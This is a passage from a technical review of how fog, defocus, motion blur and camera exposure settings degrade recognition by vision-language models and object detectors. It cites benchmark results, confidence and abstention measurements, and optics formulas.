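| Model | Clear | 62.5 m | 31.3 m | 15.6 m | 7.8 m | 1.95 m | Halfway at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99 | 97 | 92 | 74 | 38 | 25 | 12.4 m |
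| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99 | 97 | 93 | 74 | 41 | 31 | 12.1 m |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98 | 95 | 89 | 67 | 31 | 24 | 14.1 m |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96 | 94 | 87 | 68 | 36 | 29 | 13.3 m |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85 | 86 | 81 | 54 | 28 | 25 | 15.9 m |

Accuracy hardly changed as visibility fell to 62.5 m, then collapsed between about 30 m and 4 m. At 1.95 m the models did no better than on a plain grey image. The five curves are surprisingly similar, given that the models come from four families. This suggests that accuracy in fog depends more on how much information the image loses than on the choice of model, at least among small models.

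A driving system would meet the same difficulty at visibilities well above 16 m, because it must recognize objects that are farther away and look smaller than those in these photographs. Each object here fills at least 3% of the image, and the typical scene has a median depth of 13.8 m. For an object 7 m away (an assumed distance), a visibility of 12.4 m gives a transmission of 11%. For a pedestrian 70 m away, transmission is already that low at a visibility of 124 m, and the pedestrian appears a tenth as tall as at 7 m.

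The figures in metres also depend on the estimated distances, whose scale Fauzan and Surya did not check. If the true distances are 1.5 times the estimates, every visibility in the table must also be multiplied by 1.5. The fog is synthetic and equally thick everywhere, with no added sensor noise. The models' scores are not fully comparable because Qwen3-VL-4B answered questions on only the first 400 images and Gemma-4-E2B on only the first 600. The study has no human comparison, has not been peer-reviewed, and offers no direct evidence about larger models.

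### Confidence and the option to abstain

A model that fails in thick fog is less dangerous if its confidence also falls, because the system around it can then slow down or ask a person. Fauzan and Surya measured confidence in two ways. Internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, relative to the other options. Stated confidence is the number from 0 to 100 that the model writes when prompted to rate how sure it is. In separate runs, they added a fifth option for declining to answer, worded either as "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or as "I don't know".

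| Model | Accuracy at 1.95 m | Internal confidence at 1.95 m | Stated confidence at 1.95 m | Chose "too unclear" at 7.8 m | Chose "I don't know" at 7.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 81% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 84% | 61% | 95% | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 68% | 93% | 97% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 79% | 100% | 92% | 91% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 38% | No usable number | 100% | 99% |

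At 1.95 m, four of the models performed at or near chance but kept a mean internal confidence of 68 to 84%. SmolVLM2's confidence did fall with its accuracy, but it was already low on clear images, at 70% compared with an accuracy of 85%.

Fauzan and Surya summarise the gap as a "blind spot", the ratio between the visibility at which accuracy reaches its halfway point and the visibility at which confidence does. In fog, the internal confidence of the four confident models never fell to its halfway point, so the paper reports a ratio of at least 6.2. This is 12.1 m, the lowest halfway point in the table, divided by 1.95 m, the lowest visibility tested. Thicker fog would probably not have lowered the four models' internal confidence any further, because it was 69 to 84% on the plain grey image, almost exactly what it was in the thickest fog.

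In thin fog, internal confidence is still useful for deciding which answers to trust. For Qwen3-VL-2B at 62.5 m visibility, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 98% of the time. This fell to 89% at 15.6 m and 53% at 1.95 m (chance would be 50%). But a fixed confidence threshold is risky. At visibilities of 15.6 m and below, in fog and in a similar underwater test, three of the models were correct on only 45 to 50% of the answers they gave with at least 90% internal confidence.

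On 300 of the images, the researchers told two models to state low confidence if the image was too unclear to be sure, but this did not help. At 1.95 m visibility, Qwen3-VL-2B still stated an average confidence of 96% while answering 22% of the questions correctly.

The option to abstain worked much better, but its wording mattered for Qwen3-VL-2B, which chose "too unclear" for 85% of the questions at 7.8 m and "I don't know" for only 53%. The two wordings made almost no difference for Gemma-4-E2B. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of the questions even on clear images, so the option is useless for that model.

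Letting a model abstain can also lose correct answers. At 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-2B got 26% of the four-option questions wrong, but it declined to answer 44% when given the extra option to abstain. Even if it declined every question it would have got wrong, at least 18% of all questions were ones it declined but had answered correctly without that option. This may be acceptable in a car that can slow down, but may not be if an operator has to check every refusal.

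The "too unclear" option hardly worked with yes-or-no questions. The researchers asked whether the object in the box belonged to a named category, once with the true category and once with a false one. In the thickest fog, the models they report on answered "no" to almost everything, so they were right exactly half the time. The four confident models had an internal confidence of 92 to 100% on these questions, and at 7.8 m they chose "too unclear" for at most 10% of them. LLaVA-OneVision behaved similarly in the dark rooms of *DarkQA*, where it missed most of the objects that were present. If a system asks such a model whether there is a pedestrian ahead, the model may confidently answer "no" only because nothing is visible in the image.

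### Fog levels in metres

ImageNet-C grades its fog from 1 to 5. The fog is a cloudy pattern that doesn't depend on how far away objects are, so no level corresponds to an exact visibility in metres. Fauzan and Surya estimated equivalents by finding, for each photograph, the visibility at which physical fog would leave the same contrast. The medians for levels 1 to 5 were 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m, all above the range in which the five models' accuracy collapsed. Accuracy at every level stayed within 5 percentage points of its value on clear images, so someone who tested these models only on ImageNet-C would conclude that fog hardly affects them.

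The conversion is rough. At a single level, the equivalent visibility varied by a factor of 6 to 8 between photographs, even with the highest and lowest tenths excluded. The researchers also replaced their planned measure of contrast after it gave the absurd result that level 5 was clearer than level 1. The finding that even level 5 was too mild to make these models fail still holds, because the accuracy figures do not depend on the conversion.

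Driving studies have a similar problem with their labels. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) notes that fog annotations follow no common standard. It adds fog to driving images from Waymo, a robotaxi company, and calls a $\beta$ of 0.03 "light". In *FogDrive*, a synthetic driving dataset, the same value is "moderate". Many studies also define visibility at 5% contrast instead of 2%, which makes $V = 2.996/\beta$ and gives a visibility 23% lower for the same fog. The table converts all visibilities to the 2% definition, $V = 3.912/\beta$. Foggy Cityscapes is the set of street photographs to which Sakaridis and colleagues added fog.

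| Fog | $\beta$ per metre | Visibility (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes, lightest level | 0.005 | 782 m |
| Foggy Cityscapes, middle of the three usual levels | 0.01 | 391 m |
| FogDrive, "light" | 0.018 | 217 m |
| Foggy Cityscapes, thickest of the three usual levels | 0.02 | 196 m |
| FogDrive, "moderate"; Waymo images, "light" | 0.03 | 130 m |
| ImageNet-C, level 1 (median estimate) | 0.036 | 110 m |
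| FogDrive, "dense"; Waymo images, "moderate" | 0.06 | 65 m |
| ImageNet-C, level 5 (median estimate) | 0.071 | 55 m |
| Waymo images, "very heavy" | 0.12 | 33 m |
| Halfway point of the five VLMs | 0.25 to 0.32 | 12 to 16 m |

### Detecting objects in synthetic fog

Foggy Cityscapes has been a standard test for detectors since 2018. Researchers train a detector on labelled clear photographs, adapt it to unlabelled foggy ones, and measure how well it finds people and vehicles in fog. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists an mAP of 32.0% for an early method from 2018, about 51 to 53% for the best methods of 2022 to 2024, and 57.6% for its own method. The new method uses DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images, to label the foggy photographs automatically, and a smaller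 detector learns from those labels.

Much of this progress may no longer require any special training for fog. In *FogTTA* (2026), a modern detector called RF-DETR also reaches 57.6% by adapting while in use. Adapting added only 1.5 points, so the same detector scored about 56.1% after training on clear images alone. That is higher than nearly every earlier method in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, most of which adapted an older detector. The two studies may differ in their test settings, so small differences between their scores mean little. The fog is also fairly thin. Even at the thickest of the three usual levels, 37% of the light from a car 50 m away still gets through.

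Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) tested thicker fog in *FogDrive*. They used a driving simulator to create 666 scenes containing about 133,000 moments, each in clear air and at three fog densities. Only the fog differs between versions, so the comparison isolates its effect. They trained YOLOv8, a common detector, in different ways and measured how well it found cars and trucks up to 100 m away. The scores are mAP, from 0 to 1, and the visibilities follow the 2% convention.

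| Detector | Clear | Light (217 m) | Moderate (130 m) | Dense (65 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 0.692 | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| Same detector, after software removes the fog | | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Trained on fog of the same density | | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

At a visibility of 217 m, the detector trained on clear images had already lost 19% of its score, while the VLMs had lost almost nothing. The tasks and models are very different, but we would expect this gap from object distance alone. In FogDrive's light fog, about 17% of the light from a vehicle 100 m away reaches the camera directly, and most of the COCO objects were far closer than that. Dense fog mainly made the detector miss vehicles. Its recall fell from 62% to 25%, while its precision fell only from 81% to 69%.

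Training the detector on foggy images recovered nearly all of the loss, even in dense fog. The images must still have contained enough information to find most of the vehicles, which the detector had not learned to use. The same was true of traffic signs at night. In moderate fog, the retrained detector did slightly better than the original did in clear air. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to the fog hiding distracting background detail.

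The software in the second row is a method from 2009 that needs no training. The researchers also tried a modern neural network, which they trained on images of their own fog. Its output matched the clear image far more closely, pixel by pixel, but the detector did no better with it overall. The glare-removal programs in *PaniCar* also made images look better without improving detection.

Panwar and colleagues also tested three-dimensional detection, in which the system places a box around each vehicle. One system combined cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. After training on a large mix of all three fog densities, it scored 0.91 in light fog, 0.86 in moderate and 0.72 in dense. These scores cover only vehicles within about 40 m, which makes them look better than the camera results.

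Retraining probably looks more effective here than it would on a road. Each retrained camera detector was tested on the same density of fog it was trained on, and the fog equation adds no photon noise, which would hide faint differences. Half of the scenes are at night, but their fog follows the daytime equation, which leaves out light scattering back from headlights. The dataset also has no pedestrians or cyclists, who are smaller than cars and harder to detect in fog.

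### Results in real fog

In 2017, Sakaridis and colleagues tested whether training on synthetic fog helps with real fog, using 101 real foggy photographs, about half of them taken with a phone around Zurich. A segmentation model trained on clear streets had a mean IoU of 34.9%. Further training on 498 of their synthetic images raised the mean IoU to 37.8% overall and from 52.4% to 57.4% for the most common classes. On synthetic images, the gain was largest for parts of the scene more than 50 m away. Models trained at one fog density also worked well in thinner fog but got worse in thicker fog. Removing the fog with software before running the original model did not help on the real photographs, and two of the three programs lowered the score below 30%.

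Four years later, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) built a larger test, *ACDC*, from several days of driving in Switzerland in real fog, rain and snow and at night. They kept the parts of the recordings where each condition was strong and labelled 4,006 images, about 1,000 per condition. They also drove each route in clear daylight, and the annotators could use the matching clear image and the video to label areas that nobody could make out in the foggy image alone. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image.

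The table shows the mean IoU of HRNet, one of the best segmentation models of its time. HRNet scored 80.4% on Cityscapes, the clear street photographs it was first trained on.

| HRNet (2021) | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images (Cityscapes) | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| Trained on ACDC | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

Training on only 1,600 images from ACDC, 400 of which showed fog, nearly doubled the score in real fog. This supports the main result of FogDrive with real photographs. However, ACDC's training and test images come from the same camera and country, so part of the gain may come from learning what Swiss roads look like through that camera.

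The average hides low scores for people, which matter for safety. A second model, DeepLabv3+, was trained separately for each condition. In fog it scored 98% for sky and 94% for road but only 54% for people. Its scores for people were 67% at night, 71% in rain and 78% in snow. Riders and bicycles also had their lowest scores in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that distant people are especially difficult because they cover few pixels and the fog removes most of their contrast. The scenes differ between conditions, so the comparison is not exact, but the pattern fits the equation.

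Training on synthetic fog was a weak substitute for training on real fog in this test. A model trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6% on ACDC's foggy images, no better than the 46.4% of RefineNet, a segmentation model trained only on clear images. A model trained on both synthetic fog and real foggy images from Zurich reached 51.2%. These results are from 2021, and better rendering may have narrowed the gap since then.

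Newer segmentation models score much higher than older ones, but still do much worse on ACDC than on Cityscapes. In *FRIEREN* (2025), a model scores 81.9% on Cityscapes and 61.9% on ACDC without training on any ACDC images. The best model trained only on Cityscapes in the 2021 study scored 43.7% across ACDC's four conditions. Adapting the newer model to unlabelled ACDC images raised its score to 66.1%, still below the 75.0% that HRNet reached in 2021 with labelled ones. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) builds on large pretrained models, including DINOv2, and still treats ACDC as a challenging test. For detection, Zhang and colleagues improved on the previous DINOv2-based method by 4.0 points in ACDC's fog and by 1.9 points at night.

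ACDC does not include visibility measurements, so its scores cannot be matched to a visibility in metres. Images of thick real fog are also rare. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) notes that only a few driving datasets contain real fog and that visibility in all of them is relatively good. Fog machines can produce much thicker fog on demand, but the recordings made with them show only a handful of staged scenes.

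## What do missed focus and movement during the exposure do to recognition?

Blur spreads the light from each point of a scene over several neighbouring pixels. Fog lowers the contrast of a distant object of any size, whereas blur mainly removes fine detail and leaves large shapes recognisable. The effect can be calculated for a test chart with soft-edged stripes, whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. If the image smears by $b$ pixels across stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels, the share of contrast that remains is

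$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi b/p)}{\pi b/p}\right|$$

When movement smears an image by 8 pixels, stripes that repeat every 80 pixels keep 98% of their contrast and stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 64%. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels turn into even grey, because each pixel collects one full cycle of light and dark. Sharpening software can restore the contrast of the 16-pixel stripes, but not of the 8-pixel stripes, because none is left to amplify. Where a little contrast remains, sharpening also amplifies the noise, as brightening a dark image does.

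### Missed focus

The simplest model of focus replaces the camera's lens with a single thin one. With the lens focused at distance $s$, a point at distance $d$ blurs into a disc called the blur circle or circle of confusion, whose diameter is

$$c = A\cdot\frac{|d-s|}{d}\cdot\frac{f}{s-f}$$

where $A$ is the diameter of the aperture and $f$ the focal length.

This follows from geometry. Light from a point beyond the focus distance spreads into a cone that is $A$ wide at the lens and $A(d-s)/d$ wide where it crosses the plane in focus. The camera reproduces everything in that plane sharply at a scale of $f/(s-f)$, so the point appears in the image as a disc whose width is $A(d-s)/d$ times that scale. For a point nearer than the focus distance, extending the cone backwards to the plane gives the same formula.

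A 50 mm lens at f/2 has an aperture $A$ of 25 mm. If it is focused at 2 m, the cone of light from a point 4 m away is 12.5 mm wide at the plane in focus. The camera reduces this width by a factor of 39, to about 0.32 mm, which is 64 pixels on a sensor with pixels 5 µm wide. At f/16 the aperture is only 3.1 mm wide and the disc shrinks to about 0.04 mm, or 8 pixels. The table gives the result for other distances and the width of a 20 cm sign in the image.

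| Distance | Blur at f/2 | Blur at f/16 | Width of a 20 cm sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 128 px | 16 px | 2,051 px |
| 2 m (in focus) | 0 | 0 | 1,026 px |
| 4 m | 64 px | 8 px | 513 px |
| 10 m | 103 px | 13 px | 205 px |
| 40 m | 122 px | 15 px | 51 px |

Beyond the focus distance, the blur grows quickly at first and then levels off at 128 pixels for f/2, while the sign's image keeps shrinking. The blur is an eighth of the sign's width at 4 m and more than twice its width at 40 m. Missed focus therefore harms small and distant objects most when the camera has focused on something near.

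As *Video Depth-From-Defocus* (2016) explains, the defocus blur of a point depends only on its distance and the focus distance, for a given lens and aperture. A mug can therefore be sharp while the shelf behind it is blurred. Blurring the whole image evenly cannot reproduce this effect, so 3D Common Corruptions uses scene depth and has separate near-focus and far-focus tests.

Blur does not always harm a model that trains on it, because blur varies with distance and so can help show how far away an object is. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), a survey of car camera lenses, describes a system that learned to locate objects in three dimensions through a lens whose design started with deliberate blur. Its average precision on the easiest objects was 37.5%, which the survey reports as 10.8% higher than with images in focus throughout.

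### Car cameras that lose focus

Most car cameras have a fixed focus and a short focal length, which gives them a very large depth of field. For example, a 6 mm lens at f/1.8 with 3 µm pixels, focused at 6.7 m, keeps everything from 3.3 m to the horizon sharp to within one pixel of blur. Such a camera should have no visible defocus when new.

A car camera loses focus if its lens moves relative to the sensor. Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, name ageing and changing temperature as causes, and call defocus one of the main reasons why car camera images degrade. Behind an f/1.8 lens, the cone of light narrows by 1 mm for every 1.8 mm it travels, so a shift of 20 µm (an assumed figure) would blur each point into a disc about 11 µm wide, or nearly 4 pixels. This would happen at almost every distance, leaving nothing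 in the image sharp, whereas a phone that misses focus on a face usually has something else in focus.

Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, found that lens blur disproportionately harms the detection of smaller objects and that some detectors tolerate it better than others. The effect of object size fits the geometry, since 4 pixels of blur across the whole scene would remove the details of the face and clothing from a pedestrian 100 pixels tall, but most of the outline from one 10 pixels tall.

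Blur in one camera may be enough to disable a stereo system, which measures distance by comparing the views from two cameras. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated camera faults in driving images, including 25 settings of blur. Blur had an effect similar to that of large brightness faults, which severely reduced detection even when they affected only one of the two cameras.

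Changing the shape of a car camera's aperture made no significant difference to detection precision in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025), which compared circular, horizontal, vertical and plus-shaped openings at low and high gain. The statistics imply only about five results per aperture, however, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

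### How real lenses blur

Real lenses contain several glass elements, and even at the right focus they don't bring all the light from a point back to a point. The pattern that a single point of light makes on the sensor is the point spread function. In the thin-lens model it is an even disc. Real lenses distort it through imperfections called aberrations:

- Spherical aberration occurs because light passing near the rim of the lens focuses at a different distance from light passing through the middle.
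- Coma gives points away from the centre of the image a tail like a comet's.
- Astigmatism makes lines in different directions focus at different distances, so the blur stretches in one direction.
- Trefoil gives the blur three corners.
- Chromatic aberration occurs because glass bends blue light more than red, which leaves coloured fringes along edges.

The blur pattern usually changes from the centre of the image to its edge, so a pedestrian in the corner of the frame can look different from the same pedestrian in the middle, even at the same distance and focus setting.

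Lee, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, built a program that reproduces much of this by tracing light through 700 published lens designs. It divides each scene into layers by distance, so that near objects correctly hide far ones, and it computes the blur before applying the camera's brightness curve. Computing the blur after the curve makes blurred edges visibly too dark. At a blurred edge between black and white, a pixel that receives half the light of the white side should have a value of about 188 out of 255, but averaging the stored values of 0 and 255 gives 128.

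Real pairs of blurred and sharp photographs have problems too. Researchers usually make them by photographing a scene twice with different apertures. Lee and colleagues point out that the brightness and alignment often shift between the two shots, and that the supposedly sharp one can still contain some blur. A program that restores the image perfectly may then score badly because its reference is wrong.

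### OpticsBench

*Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) introduced OpticsBench to test whether the shape of the blur affects classification. ImageNet-C simulates missed focus with a uniform, colourless disc. OpticsBench replaces the disc with patterns for astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus combined with spherical aberration, each with separate versions for red, green and blue.

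The patterns come from Zernike polynomials, standard mathematical shapes that describe how a lens deforms a wave of light. Each shape corresponds to one kind of aberration, so the researchers could introduce one at a time. They matched each pattern in size and sharpness to the ImageNet-C disc at each of the five severity levels, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from the shape and colour of the blur rather than its amount. They applied the four kinds of aberration at all five levels to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, which produced a million test images.

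In *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) extended the test to other tasks. The table shows averages over the models they list and all kinds and levels of blur.

| Task | Models | Sharp | OpticsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 13 | 76.6% | 42.7% |
| Flowers, 102 species | 5 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
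| Stanford Cars, makes and models | 5 | 88.0% | 35.2% |
| COCO, object detection (mAP) | 8 | 46.8 | 25.7 |

Accuracy fell most for car models, to 11.1% at the highest level of blur. Two saloon cars may differ only in the grille or the lights, and blur removes these small details first. Flowers differ more in overall colour and shape. The training settings also differed between the car and flower sets, which explains part of the gap.

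All eight detectors lost between 17 and 25 points of mAP on blurred images. The strongest, DINO (unrelated to the DINOv2 model in the fog studies), fell from 58.4 to 37.4, and an older one, Faster R-CNN, fell about as much, from 37.4 to 16.6. Errors in naming an object roughly doubled on average, while errors in placing the box decreased slightly.

The shape of the blur also affected which models did best. Müller and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on ImageNet-C's disc blur and on each aberration, then compared the disc ranking with each of the others using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among models without special robustness training, tau at the fourth severity level was 0.36 for defocus with spherical aberration, 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.29 for trefoil and 0.06 for coma. A tau of 0.36 means that the two rankings order about 68%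 of model pairs the same way. For coma the figure is about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A developer who picks a model by its score on disc blur may therefore pick the wrong one for a lens with strong coma.

Training on the aberrations helped considerably. In the 2023 study, the accuracy of ResNeXt50, a classifier trained on 100 ImageNet categories, rose from 24.9% to 54.4% at the third severity level and fell only 1.8 points on sharp images. It gained 33 points on astigmatism and 24 on the plain disc blur, which was absent from its training. At the highest severity level it still reached only 28.5%, which suggests that blur this strong permanently removes much of the information. The comparison model was trained without any other image edits, so the gain would probably be smaller with a modern training recipe.

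Müller and colleagues say that real lenses blur a whole image less than the test's higher levels do, although a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall may be blurred as badly. The test also applies one blur pattern to the whole image, does not account for distance and adds no sensor noise. LensCorruptions, a newer set in the 2025 study, covers more of the variation. It uses 100 real lens designs, chosen from 718 to span their range of sharpness, and takes the blur at five positions between the centre and the edge of the image. Performance again varied significantly from lens to lens.

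### Movement during the exposure

If the camera or an object moves while the sensor collects light, the image slides across the pixels. For sideways movement, the length of the smear is approximately

$$b \approx \frac{F\,v\,t}{z}$$

where $F$ is the focal length divided by the width of a pixel, $v$ the sideways speed, $t$ the exposure time and $z$ the distance. Suppose a camera with an $F$ of 1,000 pixels looks out of the side of a car travelling at 10 m/s and photographs a lamp post 20 m away for 1/60 of a second. The car covers 17 cm in that time and the post smears over about 8 pixels. With an exposure of 1/500 of a second, the smear would be 1 pixel.

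A forward-facing camera has less blur in the middle of the frame, because a car straight ahead hardly moves across the image. Objects at the side of the road move across it faster as the camera approaches them. If the camera travels at 30 m/s with the same 1/60-second exposure, a sign 3 m to the side of its path smears by about 4 pixels when it is 20 m ahead and by 15 pixels when it is 10 m ahead.

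The smear from rotation does not depend on distance. If the camera turns at $\omega$ radians per second, the smear near the centre of the image is about $F\omega t$. A turn of 30° per second smears an object by about 9 pixels, whether the object is 10 m or 1 km away.

*DINO-Detect* (2025), a study of software for recognising AI-generated images, distinguishes camera shake, which blurs the whole frame, from object movement, which blurs only part of it. Both kinds of blur get worse in dim light because cameras use longer exposures.

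Rolling shutter can also distort moving objects. Many sensors expose and read their rows one after another, so the lower rows show the scene slightly later than the upper ones. In the lamp post example, the image moves 500 pixels per second. If the sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows (an assumed figure), a post 8 m tall covers 400 of them and leans by 4 pixels. Spinning wheels and propellers can appear bent into curves. A shorter exposure time makes each row sharper but does not straighten the post, because the delay between the rows remains. A global shutter avoids this distortion by exposing all rows at the same time.

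### Small objects and ambiguous boxes

Motion blur makes it unclear where a detector's box belongs. The correct box could mark the object's position at the start of the exposure, its position at the end, the average of the two, or the whole smear.

The table shows the effect for a person 0.5 m wide, with the same camera and 1/60-second exposure. The last column compares the person's box at the start and end of the turn.

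| Distance | Width of the person | Smear, driving past at 10 m/s | Smear, turning at 30° per second | Overlap (IoU) of start and end boxes during the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 50 px | 17 px | 9 px | 0.70 |
| 20 m | 25 px | 8 px | 9 px | 0.48 |
| 40 m | 13 px | 4 px | 9 px | 0.18 |
| 80 m | 6 px | 2 px | 9 px | 0 |

When the car drives past a person, the smear is a third of the person's width at every distance, because both shrink equally with distance. When the camera turns, the smear stays the same size while the person shrinks, so the smear obscures a distant person. Camera shake is mostly rotation, so it harms distant objects more than near ones. Even when the smear is proportional to the object's size, distant objects are harder to recognize because they cover fewer pixels.

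The last column shows a problem with the scoring. Detection tests commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled box. For the person at 20 m, even a perfect box for the end of the exposure would fail if the label marked the start. At 80 m, the two boxes do not touch. A low score on blurred images can therefore mean either that the detector missed the person or that it found the person but the label marks a different moment.

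### Detectors and simulated camera shake

Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, studied both problems with Faster R-CNN. They blurred 5,000 COCO photographs along random 96-pixel paths that imitate a shaking camera, and shortened the paths to imitate shorter exposures. The scores below are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, in percent, with the usual boxes centred on the object's average position.

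| Detector | Sharp | 4 px | 10 px | 19 px | 48 px | 96 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sharp images | 58.5 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 15.8 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Same detector, after software removes the blur | 55.5 | 49.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| Trained mostly on blurred images | 56.5 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 37.6 | 31.4 |
| Four specialised detectors | 58.6 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

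A path of about 10 pixels, close to the smear in the lamp post example, reduced the original detector's score by 44%. Training on blurred images recovered most of the loss at that level, as retraining did for fog and for traffic signs at night, but it lowered the score on sharp images by 2 points. The system in the last row avoids this drop by using a small network to estimate the type and amount of blur and then select one of four detectors, each trained differently.

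Removing the blur first helped the original detector when the blur was between 10 and 48 pixels, though much less than retraining did. It also made the process take about twelve times as long. Deblurring images for the retrained detector made its results worse, probably because it had learned from blurred images rather than restored ones. The deblurring program dates from 2017, and Sayed and Brostow acknowledge that a better one might change the result.

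The study simulated three types of camera shake, from nervous jitter to almost straight movement. Its supplement prints identical scores for all three, so readers cannot tell which type harms recognition most. The simulated blur is also uniform across each photograph, so the study does not cover the uneven blur caused by moving objects, differences in distance or rolling shutter.

Sayed and Brostow then tested larger labels that enclose the whole smear. With a 96-pixel path, a detector trained and tested on these larger boxes scored 38.4, compared with 31.4 for ordinary boxes. Part of the gain may come from an easier target, because the same shift matters less to a large box. Without retraining, the original detector scored 5.2 on the larger boxes and 4.6 on the ordinary ones, so the labels alone don't explain its failure.

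Misplaced labels in the training data substantially lowered detection scores. Some simulated blur starts at the object's true position and smears it to one side, which leaves the label off-centre. An earlier detection benchmark with the ImageNet-C corruptions has this flaw. When Sayed and Brostow trained with such blur, the score at 96 pixels fell from 31.4 to 25.7.

The best box depends on its use. A robot that must not hit anything can use the larger box, because it covers everywhere the object was during the exposure. For a tracker that predicts the object's next position, the box at the end of the exposure is better, because the centre of the smear shows where the object was half an exposure earlier.

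### Tests with real motion blur

Real blurred photographs rarely come with a sharp version for comparison. *iPhoneBlur* (2026) describes two datasets that provide both. The GoPro dataset has 3,214 pairs, made by averaging consecutive frames from a camera that records 240 frames a second. The movement is real, but an object that moves 20 pixels between frames can appear as a row of separate copies instead of a continuous smear. The RealBlur dataset has 4,738 pairs captured through a beam splitter, a partly reflecting piece of glass that sends the same view to two cameras. One camera records real blur with a long exposure, while the other takes a sharp image with a short one.

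Sayed and Brostow also tested their detectors on RealBlur. Its objects had not been labelled, so they used a stronger detector's results on the sharp photographs as the reference. The original detector scored 42.4 on the sharp versions and 29.0 on the blurred ones. After training on simulated shake, it scored 40.9 and 35.6, so the drop caused by blur shrank from 13.4 points to 5.3. Training on simulated shake therefore prepared the detector fairly well for real blur, whereas training on synthetic fog was a weak substitute for real fog in the 2021 tests. Software deblurring did not help the original detector on RealBlur (28.8), although it raised the score from 24.4 to 31.8 on REDS, a dataset made by averaging video frames.

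*BOCCHI* (Chen et al., 2026) contains 633 real photographs from five makes of camera, in which people outlined the areas blurred by movement. Chen et al. made it partly because they think blur from averaged video does not reflect real blur. A program that finds such areas could mark the parts of an image where a detector may be unreliable, but the dataset does not measure detection itself. *SSMB* (2026) finds distinctive points that software can match between photographs. It still uses computed motion blur because its field has no dedicated benchmark. Even its test of locating a camera in a real German city, by day and at night, adds artificial blur to the photographs.

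## How do camera settings trade noise, blur and depth of field against one another?

Noise, missed focus and motion blur have different causes, but the same exposure settings control all three. In bright light, a camera can use a small aperture, a short exposure time and a low gain and still produce a good image. In dim light, at least one setting has to change to keep the image bright enough. A wider aperture reduces the depth of field, a longer exposure blurs whatever moves, and a higher gain makes the noise visible. Photographers call this trade-off the exposure triangle.

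### What each setting costs

Suppose a camera hangs over a conveyor belt and photographs the labels on parcels. It has a 50 mm lens and 5 µm pixels, and is focused at 2 m, the distance to the tops of the tallest parcels. The tops of low parcels are 2.5 m away. The belt moves at 0.5 m/s, and a pixel on white paper collects 10,000 photons at f/2 and 1/60 s. The formulas for photon noise and blur give these results for other settings.

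| Aperture and exposure time | Photons per pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio | Smear on a tall parcel | Focus blur on a low parcel | Extra gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f/2, 1/60 s | 10,000 | 100 | 42 px | 26 px | None |
| f/2, 1/1000 s | 600 | 24 | 2.5 px | 26 px | 17 times |
| f/16, 1/60 s | 156 | 12 | 42 px | 3 px | 64 times |
| f/5.6, 1/250 s | 306 | 17 | 10 px | 9 px | 33 times |
| f/16, 1/1000 s | 9 | 3 | 2.5 px | 3 px | 1,067 times |

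Shortening the exposure from 1/60 s to 1/1000 s cuts the light by a factor of about 17. The signal-to-noise ratio falls by the square root of that, about 4. But the motion blur also shrinks from 42 pixels to 2.5, which may determine whether small print is readable.

Going from f/2 to f/16 makes the opening 8 times narrower, so it cuts the light 64-fold and the signal-to-noise ratio 8-fold. The focus blur also becomes 8 times smaller. (At f/16 the light spreads out slightly as it passes through the small opening, an effect called diffraction, which adds about 4 pixels of blur to everything.)

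Doing both leaves about 9 photons per pixel. The labels would have little blur but a lot of noise, and a read noise of 5 electrons would lower the signal-to-noise ratio further, from 3 to 1.6. The extra gain would also make bright areas clip sooner, because each pixel would reach its maximum value with less light.

The trade-off fits in one formula. The number of photons grows with the brightness of the scene $E$, the exposure time and the square of the aperture's diameter. Smear is proportional to the exposure time and focus blur to the diameter. For a given lens, object and speed, and as long as photon noise dominates,

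$$\mathrm{SNR} \propto c\,\sqrt{E\,b}$$

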